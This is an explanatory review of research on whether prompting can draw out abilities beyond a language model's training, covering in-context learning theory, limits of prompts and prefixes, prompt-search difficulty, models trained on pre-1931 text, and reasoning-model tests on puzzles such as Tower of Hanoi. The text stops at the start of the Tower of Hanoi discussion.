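# Prompting large language models: generalisation beyond training and the effect of prompt quality on measured capability

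## What a prompt does and what "beyond training" can mean

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, worked examples and follow-up messages. The same model can fail a task under one prompt and do it well under another. Can a prompt produce abilities beyond what the model learned in training, or can it only make use of what the model already learned? And how much does the quality of the prompt change the ability that a test measures? Answering these questions requires defining "beyond training" and "ability", because people use both terms to mean several different things.

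### Training and prompting

Developers make a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large collection of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on hundreds of gigabytes of text. Nobody sorts this text by task, but the model still learns abilities that help predict it. For example, knowing some French helps a model predict the English half of a bilingual page.

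In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model to follow instructions and to reason, either by having it imitate good answers or by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The original GPT-3 had no post-training, which is probably one reason its behaviour depended so heavily on wording.

Once training ends the weights stay fixed, and a prompt works only by changing what the model's predictions are conditioned on. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of an answer. The probability of that answer is

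$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A new prompt gives the same function a new input $x$. Under the same formula, writing out intermediate steps can help a model because each token it produces becomes part of the text that later tokens depend on.

In his July 2020 post *GPT-3* on arr.am, Arram Sabeti describes giving GPT-3 the same invented story title and author under four different opening lines and collecting five stories for each. The line announcing an award-winning story produced stories with pilgrims at an altar and a swarm of ancient buses. The line mentioning fanfiction.net produced plainer prose with more spelling mistakes. This is one person's reading of twenty stories, but the mechanism is clear enough. A purely pretrained model continues a document the way such a document would probably continue, so clumsy writing is the correct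 prediction when the opening suggests a clumsy writer.

### Where the question came from

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 on dozens of tasks without updating its weights. They compared prompts with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot) and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). In one task, the model had to recover a word that had random punctuation marks or spaces inserted between its letters. It succeeded 8% of the time with the instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with many. They called this ability to pick up a task from the prompt "in-context learning".

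*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, leaves open whether the model learns anything new from the examples in a prompt. Its definition of in-context learning covers both learning a task from scratch and recognising one met in training, and it places real tasks on a spectrum between the two. It says that translation must be learned in pretraining, while unscrambling words is probably learned from the examples in the prompt. Later usage has been less careful. According to *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, practitioners often say "in-context learning" when they mean that a model appears to learn something new.

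People with early access to GPT-3 kept finding that its failures went away when they rewrote the prompt. On 17 July 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern reminded other users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means drawing an answer from the model's probabilities. Gwern added that some other prompt and settings eventually worked in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had failed. Sabeti reached the same view that month.

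*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) argues that the examples in a prompt "locate" a task the model has already learned. Ten pairs of sentences are too few to teach anyone French, so if they improve a model's translations, they must do so by indicating which task to perform and in what format. If so, a prompt with no examples should do just as well, provided that it identifies the task clearly.

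They tried this on French-to-English translation, scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. On Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, their reproduction of OpenAI's zero-shot prompt scored 18.7 and their ten-example version scored 27.9. A bare layout, "French: [sentence]" followed by "English:", scored 33.3 with no examples. Adding one example to that layout lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as the start of a continuing story.

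The result is good evidence that OpenAI's zero-shot prompts had understated the model's ability. It is weaker evidence for the general theory, because it covers only one task, and on a smaller model the colon layout scored slightly below the ten-example prompt. The score OpenAI originally reported with 64 examples, 38.3, was higher than any that Reynolds and McDonell obtained, though they could not repeat that test because their access was limited. Translation is also the easiest case for their view, since nobody supposed that GPT-3 had learned French from a prompt. The jump from 8% to 67% on unscrambling is harder to explain by task location alone, although later theory defines "locating a task" in precise mathematical terms that cover more than one might expect.

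### Four meanings of "beyond training"

In its mildest sense, "beyond training" means a new instance of a trained task. GPT-3 answered 80% of 2,000 three-digit additions correctly, and Brown and colleagues found only 17 of those problems (0.8%) in its training data. Its wrong answers often came from a missed carry, which suggests flawed calculation rather than recall from a memorised table. New instances can also be harder. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, a benchmark of generated mathematics problems, train models to count the rectangles that fit inside an octagon and then test them on a dodecagon. GPT-3's accuracy fell to about 10% on five-digit sums, so accuracy at one problem size does not guarantee accuracy at another.

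A stronger form of generalisation is combining trained skills in a new way. *OMEGA* trains a model to find the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and, separately, to factorise polynomials. It then tests the model on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, a combination that does not appear in the training set.

"Beyond training" can also mean that training did not contain the task or rule at all. Brown and colleagues told GPT-3 that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and asked for a sentence using the word. The model wrote of people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes", giving the invented verb a plausible past tense. An invented word can safely be assumed to be new, but it is hard to establish that most other tasks are absent from a training set the size of the web. The GPT-3 team could not confirm that scrambled words were missing from theirs.

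*OMEGA* adds a related case in which the kind of problem is familiar but the method is new. The training problems can be solved by listing cases one by one, while the test problem can be solved by overcounting and subtracting the excess. Here, though, "training" means the small set of problems on which Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their models, all of which had been pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. Researchers call data or tasks unlike those in training "out of distribution", but the term is vague unless they specify which training they mean and how the data or tasks differ from it.

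The last meaning is a result new to humanity. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that runs a Gemini model in a harness, software that gives the model tools, repeated attempts or copies of itself to work with. One copy proposes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it. Mathematicians had defined certain constants in arithmetic geometry, called eigenweights, and could calculate some of them but had no general formula. A person asked Aletheia for the eigenweights of one family of groups, then of two more. Each time it returned a fully correct solution, using techniques from algebraic combinatorics unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had raised the problem.

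These meanings do not form a ranking. The eigenweight proofs were new to the world, but they rest on known tools, so for the model they may have been a new combination of trained skills. An invented verb lies outside training, yet a child can use it. A problem listed as open is not always new, either. Aletheia solved a problem of Paul Erdős that a well-known database listed as open, but Feng and colleagues then found that it was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 selection test for the Chinese mathematical olympiad team. They left it out of their classification of results.

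### What the prompt contributed

When a model succeeds with a prompt, whoever wrote the prompt deserves part of the credit, and how much depends on what the prompt supplied. A prompt may supply only the task, as the colon layout for translation does, since it contains no advice and no French vocabulary.

A prompt may also supply a method or induce more effort. The best-known example is the phrase "let's think step by step", which raised scores on mathematics problems by getting models to write out their reasoning before the answer, known as a chain of thought. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, trace how developers then built this technique into post-training. The resulting reasoning models write a chain of thought without being asked, so users no longer need the skill to prompt for one. A harness can add effort too. On the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved,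 the same underlying model in a different harness, Gemini Deep Think, solved eight while using about twice the computing power. The comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems Aletheia had solved, but it does show that a harness can affect results without anyone adding mathematics.

Finally, a prompt may supply part of the answer. The *OMEGA* problem mentioned earlier can be solved by overcounting and then subtracting. "Check your work" would give the model a method, but "Count everything, then subtract the excess" would give it the idea being tested. A workable test is whether the same words would help with other problems of the same general sort, though some hints will be borderline.

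A person's follow-up messages can pass information about the answer to the model without anyone noticing. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) compares this danger to the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. The paper raises two questions about any such exchange: whether the follow-ups add knowledge of the problem or only urge another try, and who certifies the final answer. Even a bare "try again" can carry information if the person knows the solution and stops when it appears, and on a yes-or-no question it reveals the answer. Someone who picks the right one of $k$ attempts contributes up to $\log_2 k$ bits. An automatic checker makes the same kind of selection, but it is part of the harness and a study can report it as such.

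Some researchers measure the contribution directly. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, scores a model on one step of a task with nothing supplied, with the correct results of the earlier steps in the prompt, and with false ones. If correct earlier results raise the score sharply, the model could do the step but could not get to it unaided. For real research, we have to rely on a written record instead. *Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026), a mathematics paper produced with an AI system, lists its components and who contributed each. A human chose the object of study, the system suggested directions and threshold sets, and the human supplied or substantially repaired the arguments from analytic number theory. The paper does not treat a figure such as "80% from the AI" as a measurement, which seems right.

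When a prompt contains part of the answer, a success is evidence about the model and the person together. The eigenweight case is such strong evidence about the model alone because the human typed only three questions.

### The best score within a budget

Let $S(m, p)$ be the average score of model $m$ on some task under prompt $p$, with the harness, the computing budget and the scoring rule held fixed. This is measured capability. A study can afford to try some finite set of prompts $P_B$, where $B$ is its budget, and its best score is

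$$S_B(m) = \max_{p \in P_B} S(m, p).$$

*State of What Art?* (2024) uses the same maximum over a set of paraphrased instructions. Here, $P_B$ must also come from a set $P$ of admissible prompts, none of which contains any part of the answer. Otherwise the best prompt would state the solution, and every model that can copy would score full marks.

For any prompt in the study's set,

$$S(m, p) \;\le\; S_B(m) \;\le\; \sup_{p' \in P} S(m, p').$$

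Trying more prompts can raise the best score found but never lower it, so that score is a lower bound on what the model could be brought to do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the best performance anyone could obtain from the model. Elicitation is the effort to close this gap, which may involve a better harness, more computing power or further training as well as better prompts.

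*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines ability by average performance rather than the maximum. It counts a capability as present only if the average across prompts stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. The two measures can give very different results. On a rhyming task in *State of What Art?*, two models reached 0.74 with their best instruction but averaged 0.17 and 0.15 across all instructions. The average measures what a company's users will get from ordinary prompts, while the maximum is the right measure of what a model can be brought to do.

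Gwern's remark follows from the definitions. A model can do a task at level $\tau$ if at least one prompt $p$ in $P$ has $S(m, p) \ge \tau$. Finding one such prompt proves that the model can do the task, but disproving it would require showing that every prompt in $P$ scores below $\tau$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of just twenty tokens.

One success proves that a model has an ability only if the success wasn't luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates lucky guesses from stable ability by requiring that the chance of solving a given problem exceed a set threshold. A single right answer to a multiple-choice question proves almost nothing because the model could have guessed it, but a model won't produce a long, correct derivation by chance. Searching over prompts makes a lucky high score more likely. If wording has no effect and a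 model guesses at random on 20 yes-or-no questions, any one prompt has a 2% chance of scoring 15 or more. The best of 175 prompts, roughly the number per task in *State of What Art?*, has a 97% chance of doing so if the guesses are independent. Testing the winning prompt again on new questions guards against this.

Success on a task also proves only that the model can do that task. Holtzman and Tan recall that an early version of GPT-4 could decode a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, yet had trouble encoding with it. Success also doesn't show where the ability came from, since a remembered solution and a new one can look identical.

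Failures have more possible causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faults in the software that extracts the answer, any of which can make a model fail an item it could have solved. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if prompting or intervening on the model's internal activity can bring it out, and absent if it requires more training. A prompt can fail in either case, but a long search that finds no working prompt makes absence more likely. How much more likely depends on the chance that the search would have found a working prompt if one existed.

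## Theory and small models whose training data are known

It is hard to show that a task was absent from a large model's training data. Theorists therefore study idealised models, and experimenters train small models on data they generate themselves, so that they know exactly which tasks it included. Both approaches give more precise answers than studies of commercial models can, but mostly about simple problems involving coin flips or straight lines rather than about language.

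### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

As Sabeti's stories illustrated, a pretrained model picks up from the opening lines what sort of document it is continuing. In 2021, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is the same process. On their account, the model infers a hidden "concept" from the prompt, roughly the task or the type of source, and then predicts what usually follows under that concept. Logacheva, Hellas and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation*, restate the idea as a sum over concepts:

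$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c, x)\, p(c \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output and $c$ is a concept. The term $p(y \mid c, x)$ is the probability of the output if $c$ is the right concept, and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that $c$ is the right concept, given the prompt. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each concept:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\, p(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(x \mid c')\, p(c')}.$$

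The prior $p(c)$ is the probability of concept $c$ before any prompt, and it depends on how common $c$ was in training. The likelihood $p(x \mid c)$ is the probability of seeing prompt $x$ if $c$ is the right concept.

Suppose a model has only two tasks to choose from. Task A has a prior probability of 0.99 and task B 0.01, and each example in the prompt is four times as likely under B as under A. After $n$ examples, the odds of B are $(0.01/0.99) \times 4^n$. The probability of B is about 0.39 after three examples, 0.72 after four and 0.91 after five, so going from three examples to five switches the output from mostly A to mostly B.

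On this account, a task can be very rare in training and still be easy to elicit with a prompt. If its prior is one in a million, ten such examples make it more likely than not. But if its prior is exactly zero, its probability stays at zero after any number of examples, and the model performs whichever of its trained tasks fits the prompt best.

Why would a neural network follow this formula? Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give the argument. Training minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose the training sequences come from a mixture of tasks with overall distribution $\xi$, and let $\pi$ be the model's distribution. Then the model's expected loss exceeds the lowest loss possible without being told the task by

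$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\!\left[\log \frac{\xi(x)}{\pi(x)}\right] \ge 0,$$

which is zero only when $\pi = \xi$. The mixture's own next-token predictions are exactly the Bayesian sum above. A network with enough capacity that trains to convergence must therefore make the same predictions, adapting to each new sequence through its internal activity while its weights stay fixed.

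Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of 100 coin flips, using a new coin for each sequence with a chance of heads anywhere between 0 and 1. The ideal predictor is Laplace's rule, which gives the probability of heads on the next flip as $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips. A coin with a chance of heads of exactly 0.2 almost certainly never came up in training, but a long enough run of flips from such a coin will still bring the prediction close to 0.2.

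Reynolds and McDonell's idea that prompts "locate" a task can therefore include what most people would call learning. When the concepts form a continuous range, locating one can mean estimating a number that never occurred in training. GPT-3's ability to unscramble words may be a similar case. The web need not contain that exact puzzle if it has enough anagrams, misspellings and garbled text to give some nearby concept a positive prior.

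This account is hard to test on a large language model because nobody can list the model's concepts or their priors. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to say what counts as substantially new for such a model. They also give reasons why real models may depart from the ideal, including limited data, imperfect optimisation and inputs unlike any in training. The order of independent examples in a prompt should not affect a Bayesian predictor, but Logacheva and colleagues cite evidence that an example's position does affect language models.

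### What a prompt cannot change

The coin experiments also show where prompting fails. After pretraining, Genewein and colleagues tried to adapt their networks to new targets, either by putting a short prefix before the flips or by changing the weights. The first target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. They tried all 64 possible prefixes of six flips, but even the best did not make the predictions optimal, because six flips are too little evidence to determine a coin's bias. A "soft" prefix of six vectors did make them optimal. An optimisation procedure adjusts these vectors freely, and they need not correspond to any actual tokens.

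The second target was a mixture in which each sequence came from either a 20% coin or an 80% coin with equal probability. Adjusting the weights gave optimal predictions, but no prefix did, not even a soft prefix of 25 vectors. Each coin on its own was within the training range. But when every bias is equally likely in advance, any run of flips produces a posterior with a single peak, so it cannot produce one with peaks at both 0.2 and 0.8.

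This failure may not carry over to language models. A prompt for a coin network can contain only flips, but a user can tell a language model in words that the coin is one of two kinds. Training text contains plenty of such explanations, so a mixture of the two kinds could be a concept with its own positive prior. The worked example illustrates a more general limit, which is that no prompt will get an ideal Bayesian predictor to produce behaviour unlike that of any task in its training mixture.

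*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derives a related limit from the workings of the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. Transformers use an operation called attention to combine information from different positions in the text. At each position, attention takes a weighted average of vectors from that position and earlier ones. The paper shows that neither prompts nor soft prefixes can change the relative weights that attention gives to different parts of the content.

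A formula in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), a later paper on tuned prefixes, makes the reason easy to see. Let $a_j$ be the strength of the match between the current position and position $j$ in the content, and let $v_j$ be the vector at position $j$. Let $b_k$ and $u_k$ be the same quantities for the prefix. The output of attention is

$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j + \sum_k b_k u_k}{\sum_j a_j + \sum_k b_k}.$$

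A prefix adds its own vectors to the average and makes the denominator larger, which shrinks every content weight by the same factor and leaves the ratio between $a_3$ and $a_7$ unchanged. A prefix therefore cannot make a layer that attends to the third word attend to the seventh instead, even if a new task requires it. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can draw out existing skills but cannot teach tasks that need new attention patterns.

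The algebra is exact for one layer with fixed inputs. Large models have many layers, and a prefix changes what the first layer passes to the second, so it can also change the match strengths in the second layer. The constraint is therefore looser in a deep model than in a single layer.

In the coin experiments, Genewein and colleagues also tuned soft prefixes for an untrained transformer with random weights. With the right prefix, it predicted flips from random coins almost optimally up to the 50 flips used for tuning, after which its performance fell quickly. The same method did very little for an untrained LSTM, an older type of network, and prefixes made of actual tokens did not work. A tuned input can therefore make a network carry out a simple algorithm it never learned in training, at least when the input can be any vector.

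### A transformer that can run any program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that a single transformer $\Gamma$ with fixed weights can compute any computable function if it has the right prompt, which seems to contradict these limits. For every such function $\varphi$, there is a single prompt $\pi_\varphi$ with which $\Gamma$ turns any input $x$, however long, into $\varphi(x)$.

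They prove this by constructing the transformer by hand. The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, or halt. The transformer carries out the program one step at a time and records each step in its chain of thought, which lets it reconstruct what is on the tapes. The vocabulary has only 23 tokens. A calculation that takes a Turing machine $t$ steps takes at most on the order of $t \log t$ steps in the chain of thought. Without those written steps the result would be false, because a transformer that answers immediately cannot, in general, even determine whether a string has an odd number of ones.

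Qiu and colleagues also rule out some trivial explanations. A finite transformer cannot have memorised infinitely many functions, and a finite prompt cannot list the answers for infinitely many inputs.

The theorem establishes that a transformer can be a general-purpose computer. The prompt is its program, so whoever writes the prompt supplies the entire method. The transformer's weights are constructed in the proof, not learned from text, and the construction assumes exact arithmetic and attention that selects only the best match. It is reasonable to expect that a large language model can follow a short program in its prompt, but this theorem is not evidence that it can do so reliably over thousands of steps.

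This is consistent with the Bayesian account. If training includes enough examples of programs and their execution, then "carry out the program in the prompt" is a concept with a positive prior. An ideal predictor that infers this concept could carry out any program in the prompt, including programs that nobody had written when training ended.

### Why a working prompt can be hard to find

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how difficult it is to find a suitable "hard" prompt, meaning one made of ordinary tokens. They limit the length of the prompt to a polynomial in the length of the answer. They prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists for a given transformer and set of questions with answers is NP-complete, even for a single question. Proposed solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but no known method always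 finds a solution quickly. The proof constructs transformers for which finding a good prompt is equivalent to solving 3-SAT, the standard logic problem of deciding whether any setting of many true-or-false variables satisfies a long list of conditions.

This worst-case result shows that good prompts are extremely hard to find for some transformers. It does not show that they are hard to find for a model trained on human writing. People routinely find working prompts by writing down what they want. This works because the training text contains many requests followed by suitable responses, and post-training strengthens the pattern.

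Yu and colleagues also prove limits on prompting that depend on length. There are far fewer short prompts than long answers, so for any model and question, there is at least one long answer that no prompt much shorter than the answer can reliably produce. A short prompt also has little effect on the later parts of a very long answer. When the prompt is vastly longer than the question, the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions of the same length that end in the same token.

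These theorems are less restrictive in practice than they sound. The counting argument includes answers nobody wants, such as strings of random tokens. The drowning-out effect is guaranteed only beyond some length that depends on the model, and people routinely get good answers to short questions about long documents.

Yu and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of questions, no transformer has a polynomial-length prompt for every possible set of answers. This seems to contradict Qiu and colleagues, but Yu and colleagues explain that Qiu's transformer is a special construction. Qiu's model can also write as many intermediate steps as it needs before answering, whereas Yu's must answer directly.

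Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, used sequences of coin flips for which they could try every possible prompt. In one set-up, every training sequence comes from either a coin with a 20% chance of heads or one with a 70% chance, and the aim is to make the predictor behave as if it has the 70% coin. The best ten-flip prompt is ten heads, although a typical run from that coin, such as seven heads and three tails, is the more obvious choice. Each head multiplies the odds on the 70% coin by $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$, while each tail multiplies them by $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$. Seven heads and three tails give odds of about 340 to 1, and ten heads give about 276,000 to 1. Someone who knew the task but not the training data would have little reason to try ten heads.

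If the target is instead a 60% coin, the predictor is still limited to the two coins it was trained on. The share of heads in the best prompt then has no obvious relation to 60%. In a separate set of gambling tasks, demonstrations of expert play were also less effective than the best prompts.

A sample of the task may not be enough to identify the best prompt either. Wenliang and colleagues scored all 2,046 possible prompts of up to ten flips on samples of up to 10,000 sequences. For their transformers, the highest-scoring prompt often differed from the theoretically best one, and larger samples sometimes made a match less likely. Missing the best prompt made little difference to performance, because many others scored almost as well. The mismatch matters more to anyone trying to explain why a particular wording scored highest.

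Wenliang and colleagues point out that prompt searches on large models often use only about 200 examples. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the search may use any prompt of up to 20 tokens. A formula from Yu and colleagues then calls for about 183,000 examples to be 95% sure that every prompt's score on the sample is within ten percentage points of its true score. For a single prompt chosen in advance, a standard statistical bound requires fewer than 200. Retesting only the winning prompt on new examples therefore needs far fewer examples.

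These results weaken the evidence from a failed search for a prompt on a large model. If researchers tried only sensible wordings, they could have missed a working prompt that looks nothing like the task.

### Tasks outside the trained range

Small transformers sometimes perform tasks with a prior of zero, which should be impossible according to the Bayesian account. The clearest evidence comes from linear regression, where each task is a hidden list of weights $w$. The prompt contains pairs of an input vector $x$ and a number $y = w \cdot x$, and the model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. To do this, it must work out $w$ from the examples, at least implicitly.

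Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of different tasks in the training data. They found that this number affects whether a model learns to handle new tasks from the same distribution, and that longer lists of weights require more training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a similar design to study tasks from a region excluded from training.

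Their lists have ten weights and a fixed overall size, so each task is a point on the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere. They trained each model only on tasks within a certain angle of a fixed point, the "north pole", and tested it on tasks all the way to the south pole. The models were ten-layer transformers similar in design to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and each prompt had 50 examples.

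When the trained region extended less than about 120° from the pole, the models did well inside it and worse outside. When it extended further, they did equally well everywhere, including near the south pole, where there had been no training tasks. Adding noise to the examples moved the threshold to about 135°. Changing the number of layers or the length of the lists hardly affected it. Similar thresholds appeared in a classification task and in some non-linear tasks.

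An ideal Bayesian predictor could not do this, because its estimate of $w$ always stays inside the trained region. For a task at the south pole, it can do no better than the nearest trained task. Goddard and colleagues point out that the transformers did better than this predictor because they had not learned to make the same predictions. Transformers trained on a wide enough range of tasks performed much like ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, which works for any $w$. Those trained on a narrow range did better than least squares when the prompt had few examples, because they had learned which tasks were likely.

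The models generalised fully only when training had left out a small part of the range, so the 120° figure makes the generalisation sound larger than it was. In ten dimensions, the region within 120° of the pole covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, because most of the surface is near the equator. In three dimensions, where the threshold was about the same, it covers 75%. However, the region within 45° covers less than 1% of the ten-dimensional sphere, and models trained only on that region already did somewhat better near the south pole than the Bayesian ideal.

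Goddard and colleagues then trained another 480 models, varying the angle and the number of training tasks (from 4 to 2,048). Models trained on few tasks only memorised them. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow region could handle new tasks within that region, and only models trained on many tasks from a wide region worked everywhere.

Every task in the main experiments is linear, so they show generalisation only to new instances of a familiar kind of task. Goddard and colleagues report that in earlier studies, transformers largely failed when the type of rule changed between training and test, even after varied training. The main experiments make it plausible that broad training gives large language models abilities well outside the exact tasks it included. They don't show where the limits are, because nobody has a way to measure how different translating a poem is from debugging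 a program, as the angle does for linear tasks.

The regression experiments also raise a difficulty for the Bayesian account. Genewein and colleagues expect models to come closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve, but the models in these experiments generalised beyond their training because they fell short of that ideal. A better fit to the training data could therefore reduce this kind of generalisation, unless the data also become broader. It is not known whether better fit or broader data has the stronger effect in large models.

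Broad training data also have drawbacks. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) separate two sources of error on new tasks. The model may fail to identify the task from the prompt, or it may not have learned enough from limited training data to generalise well. They compare "light-tailed" training distributions, where unusual tasks are extremely rare, with "heavy-tailed" ones, where such tasks are merely uncommon.

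Suppose a single number describes each task, with typical tasks near zero. The prior density at 6 is about 360,000 times lower under a standard normal distribution, which has light tails, than under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails. If each example in the prompt multiplies the odds by four, as in the earlier calculation, a model with the normal prior needs about nine more examples to make up the difference. Heavy tails therefore make unusual tasks easier to reach with a prompt, but they also make learning less reliable when training data are limited, because a few extreme tasks can dominate the sample. Azizian and Hasan found support for this trade-off in experiments with simulated random processes. Large models train on so much text that the loss of reliability may be small for common skills, though perhaps not for specialised skills that little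 of the text covers.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, use the same regression problem to analyse whether a chain of thought can get around gaps in training by letting a model work out in stages what it cannot answer at once. They train a one-layer transformer to estimate $w$ directly from the examples. At test time, the model produces an estimate, adds it to its input and produces another, repeating this for $k$ steps.

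When the test tasks resemble the training tasks, more steps help. Javanmard and colleagues measure the hardness $H$ of a task by dividing the total variation in its inputs by the variation in the direction where they vary least. If the training prompts had $n$ examples each and $w$ has $d$ entries, and the test prompt has enough examples, the expected squared error after $k$ steps is at most about

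$$d\left(1 + \frac{n}{1+H}\right)^{-2k}.$$

With $n = 20$, each step cuts this bound by a factor of about 8 when $H = 10$, but only about 1.4 when $H = 100$. Reducing the bound a thousandfold takes 4 steps for the easier task and 20 for the harder one.

If training covered the relevant inputs poorly, more steps can make the answer worse. Their update rule shows why. With many examples in the test prompt, and taking one direction of the input at a time, each step multiplies the error by roughly

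$$1 - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma},$$

where $\lambda$ is how much the test inputs vary in that direction and $\gamma$ is approximately how much the training inputs did. If the two are similar, the error shrinks quickly. If $\lambda$ is three times $\gamma$, the factor is $-2$, so the error doubles at every step and is 32 times as large after five. Javanmard and colleagues interpret the directions as skills. If a task depends heavily on a skill that was scarce in training, the model overcorrects, and each further step adds to the damage. They confirmed their findings in experiments with a GPT-2-style transformer.

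This "chain of thought" consists of numerical estimates, and the model applies the same correction each time, whether or not the estimates are improving. Reasoning models write in words and can go back over their work, so they may avoid this failure. But the result gives a concrete reason why extra reasoning might not help, or might even hurt, on a task that training covered poorly.

### Models trained only on old text

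The regression models have known training data but were not trained on language. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, train language models on text from before 1931, which predates digital computers and Python. Their largest, talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on web text. According to the project's model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the twin has the same design as talkie and was trained with the same amount of computation.

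A series of old-text models and their modern counterparts were tested on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The prompt included several example functions, and each model had 100 attempts per problem. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, but their results slowly improved with scale. All of their correct solutions were either simple one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the decoder. The model copied the encoding line and changed only the plus sign to a minus.

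This is one of the best available cases of a language model using a skill that was in its prompt but not in its training data, though a very modest one. The prompt supplied the syntax and almost the entire answer, and the model contributed the idea of reversing the shift. Ciphers and subtraction are much older than 1931, so the concept was probably familiar even though the notation was new. Some small edits could also succeed by luck, since the model had 100 attempts and an automatic test picked out any that worked.

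The cut-off is also imperfect. Talkie can name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president in the 1930s and has some information about the United Nations, which shows that later text got past the filter. Levine and colleagues mention misdated documents and modern introductions to old books as possible causes. Python code seems much less likely to get in this way than a footnote about Roosevelt, but it is hard to rule out completely.

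The experiment probably understates what prompting can do for other reasons too. Talkie was trained on old books and newspapers transcribed by text-recognition software, which makes many errors. In one comparison, models trained on raw software transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie is also small by current standards, with less than a tenth of GPT-3's weights. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a much better test of whether a prompt can teach programming to a model with no programming in its training data.

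## Unfamiliar tasks given to deployed models

The companies behind the most capable models keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot leave a subject out of training as Levine and colleagues did. Instead, they usually take a task that a model does well and alter it so that a memorised answer no longer works. For example, they might replace the usual alphabet in a task with a newly shuffled one. If the model still succeeds, memory alone does not explain the result.

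Testing deployed models on altered tasks gives indirect evidence of generalisation. A model may succeed because it trained on something very close to the altered task, which nobody outside the company can check. It may fail because it lacks the ability, because the alteration made the task longer or harder, or because the prompt was poor. Several reported failures became successes once someone changed the prompt or gave the model a tool. Whether such a success shows that the model could already generalise depends on what the new prompt or tool supplied.

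### Tower of Hanoi

The best-known claim of failure comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), in which researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In one of them, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The prompt explained the rules and asked for the full list of moves, and a simulator checked each one.

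The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles but almost none with more than about eight disks. Near that size, their chains of thought also became shorter, although they were well below the 64,000-token limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

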